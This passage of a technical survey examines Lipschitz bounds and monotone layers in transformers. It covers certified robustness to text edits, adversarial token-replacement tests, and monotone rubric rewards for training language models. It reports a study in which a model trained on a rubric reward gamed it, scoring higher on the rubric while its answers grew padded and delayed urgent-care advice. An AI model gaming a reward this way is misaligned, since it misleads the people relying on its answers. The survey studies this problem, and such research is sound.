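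Another option is to limit the size of the inputs. If r can't exceed 10, the slope in the original example is at most 67. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that such a limit is a minor restriction in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But a finite bound can still be too large to be useful. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that the bound grows with the square root of the text's length. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes attention layers that are 1-Lipschitz if each layer changes its input by a small enough step, but the permitted step also depends on the range of the inputs.

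Layer normalization is also a problem, because it divides each token's numbers by their spread and so can greatly magnify tiny differences when the numbers are almost equal. Brau and colleagues explain that LipsFormer, a transformer for images, avoids this by centring the numbers without dividing by their spread, and that it compares tokens by the angle between them. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt, their two-billion-parameter image classifier, because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

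### Keeping a transformer's weights small during training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models whose bound holds at every training step. They used Muon, an optimizer that limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate η. If the program also shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, a matrix of norm 1/λ can't grow any further:

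(1/λ)(1 − ηλ) + η = 1/λ.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same fact to bound every layer throughout training. For their larger models, Newhouse and colleagues instead corrected the matrices after each step, either by dividing them by their norms or by applying a "soft cap" that mainly shrinks the largest stretch factors.

They also changed the architecture. The sum x + f(x) in a residual layer can double the difference between two inputs, so they replaced it with a weighted average of x and f(x), which is 1-Lipschitz if f is. In attention, they divided the dot products by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d, and they removed layer normalization.

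The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The norm limits use a spectral norm rescaled for each matrix's shape.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms at most 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer design, weights not limited | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
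| Weight norms at most 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Weight norms at most 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ allows the output to change by 1 when the input changes by 10⁻²⁶⁴, so it gives no useful guarantee. The bound is this large because the bounds of the individual layers are multiplied together. Two matrices of norm 16 in a feed-forward block can stretch a difference by a factor of 227, and the bound for attention grows with the size of its inputs. The true Lipschitz constant is probably much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But this measurement covers only the text in that batch, so it can't replace a bound.

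Tight bounds can work on easier tasks. A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published model, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that that model may not have been carefully tuned.

Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. In October, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Newhouse and colleagues' results support the point about training, since their modified transformer trained stably with limits on its weights and failed to train without them. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (November 2026) also uses a Lipschitz constraint in training, to help language models learn artificial "impossible" languages.

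### One changed word is a large step

The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, inserts or deletes a character, so a text can't change by a tiny amount the way an image can. Suppose a certificate covers every embedding within 0.3 of the one for "safe", and the embedding of the nearest other word is 1.2 away. The certificate then covers no word other than "safe".

Even the model with the smallest Lipschitz bound in the table, 10, guarantees little about how the output changes when one word is replaced. Each embedding has a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so two perpendicular embeddings can be 1.41 apart by that measure. The bound then allows the output to change by 14.1, easily enough to change the predicted token.

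Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They studied classifiers that recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that a chatbot can disclose that it isn't human. Small regions around an embedding were easier to verify but contained few real sentences. Regions built around paraphrases were easier still to verify and contained more real sentences. However, if the embedding model places a sentence with a different meaning inside a region, the proof guarantees the wrong answer for that sentence.

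A more direct approach is to measure distance in edits. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built text classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz in the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. They bounded each layer separately, using an existing extension of this distance to sequences of vectors. The embedding layer's bound is the larger of the longest embedding's length and the greatest distance between two embeddings. They then divided each layer by its bound. The certified radius is the margin rounded down to a whole number of edits.

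On a set of news articles, their most accurate classifier got 74.8% right. It certified 38.8% as correct under any one edit and 13.9% under any two. Testing every possible one-edit change, up to 85,686 per text, showed that 62.1% were robust to one edit, so the bound missed many of them. But certification took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

The constraint also lowered accuracy on short film reviews from 87.2% to 66.6%, when always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. These classifiers have a single convolutional layer. Extending the method to modern language models would require a bound on how much each edit can change the output of attention. It would also require a bound for the tokenizer, because one changed character can alter how a word splits into tokens.

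Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to word changes without restricting the architecture. *CluCERT* (2025) classifies many versions of a text, each keeping a random selection of its words, and bases its certificate on the votes. If each version keeps 10 of 50 words, a given word is missing from 80% of them. Changing that word can't affect those votes, so it can shift a class's share by at most 20 percentage points. *S-GBT* (2026) also certifies against word substitutions, but by limiting how much the model's gradients vary.

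Models should sometimes be sensitive to small edits. Deleting two characters turns "unsafe" into "safe", and a safety classifier should respond to that change. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six language models on programming tasks and found that fewer than half adapted when one changed word or unit altered the task. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses two lists of edits, one that preserves the meaning and one that changes it. An embedding should move little under the first and a lot under the second. A single Lipschitz bound can't express the second requirement, because it only limits how far the embedding can move.

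### Which behaviours can be stated this way?

Monotonicity requires inputs that can be ordered, and a Lipschitz bound requires a meaningful distance between inputs. Convexity requires points between any two inputs, but there are none between two sentences. The input-convex transformer for buildings could meet this requirement because its inputs were quantities such as temperatures, which have intermediate values.

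No one has found a way to state honesty or the refusal of harmful requests as one of these properties. Honesty depends on whether an answer matches what is true or what the model has grounds to believe, and a limit on how fast the answer changes does not ensure such a match. Harmfulness does not consistently rise or fall as words are added to a request. Adding "bath" before "bomb" in "How do I make a bomb?" makes the request harmless, while adding other words could make it more dangerous.

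If another model first gives each request a harm score, a designer can require that a higher score never turn a refusal into an answer. A fixed threshold is enough to satisfy this monotone rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee that harmful requests get high scores.

### A monotone score from a model's verdicts

Developers already use monotone final stages to train language models on tasks that have no automatic check, such as medical advice. A second language model, the judge, compares each answer with a list of criteria called a rubric. A formula then combines its verdicts into a reward, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher rewards. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses

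reward = Σₖ wₖgₖ, with every wₖ ≥ 0,

where gₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. A criterion for bad behaviour can be reworded so that avoiding the behaviour counts as meeting it. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) explicitly lists monotonicity as a design requirement.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) computes a reward by averaging five scores, each a linear function of a frozen language model's internal values, so the reward rises whenever one score rises and the others stay the same. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality and give more weight to criteria that distinguish better answers from worse ones. Their method assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet each criterion.

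The weighted sum guarantees that if the judge accepts one more criterion and changes no other verdict, the reward can't fall. It doesn't guarantee that a better answer gets a higher reward, because the judge can be wrong and a change in the text can affect several verdicts. The credit model in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, by contrast, is monotone at every stage, so its guarantee covers each month's data. Instead of using a weighted sum, some developers give the judge the whole rubric and have it produce the final score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation, and it doesn't provide even the weighted sum's limited guarantee.

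Monotonicity doesn't constrain trade-offs between criteria, and training can exploit them. Suppose a medical rubric has ten criteria worth 0.1 each. One answer tells the patient to go to hospital and meets two other criteria, earning 0.3. Another doesn't mention the hospital but meets five easy criteria, such as a reminder to drink water, and earns 0.5. Monotonicity doesn't determine which answer should score higher, because each meets a criterion that the other misses.

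*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this in practice. Training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on such a reward raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and one mentioned calling emergency services only after 2,165 characters. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help.

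The paper's remedy groups the criteria and counts a group only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The new reward is also monotone, since meeting another criterion can complete a group but never break one, so the improvement came from choosing a better monotone function.

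### Monotone layers inside a language model

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, put monotone layers inside the model itself. They started with T5-small, a transformer with about 60 million parameters, and replaced its feed-forward layers with

h + A⁺g(Ah).

Here h is a token's internal vector and A is a fixed matrix that measures chosen features of it, such as how severe a described risk is. The network g has non-negative weights, and A⁺ converts its output into a change to h. Raising a feature in the layer's input can therefore never lower any feature in its output.

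Cooper and colleagues left attention and normalization unconstrained, so the whole model isn't monotone, as they acknowledge. Attention alone can reverse an effect, because giving one token more weight leaves less for the others.

Cooper and colleagues tested the model on news summaries by replacing up to five tokens in each article with ones chosen to do the most damage. The attack succeeded on 19% of 100 articles, compared with 63% for an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning. A standard measure of summary quality fell only from 25.0 to 24.2. However, the attack uses gradients to choose its replacements, and they explain the lower success rate by saying that monotone layers can weaken those gradients. An attack that doesn't need gradients might succeed more often, so the result is weaker evidence than a certificate would be.

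Cooper and colleagues are optimistic, calling monotonicity a scalable design choice that they want to try in larger models. Newhouse and colleagues also see possible uses for Lipschitz transformers in privacy and control, but say progress may require a different architecture or something other than a global bound. Brau and colleagues are more sceptical about certification. For now, the evidence favours their view, because the transformer that matched its baseline on internet text has a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, and the classifiers that certify real edits have one convolutional layer and no attention.
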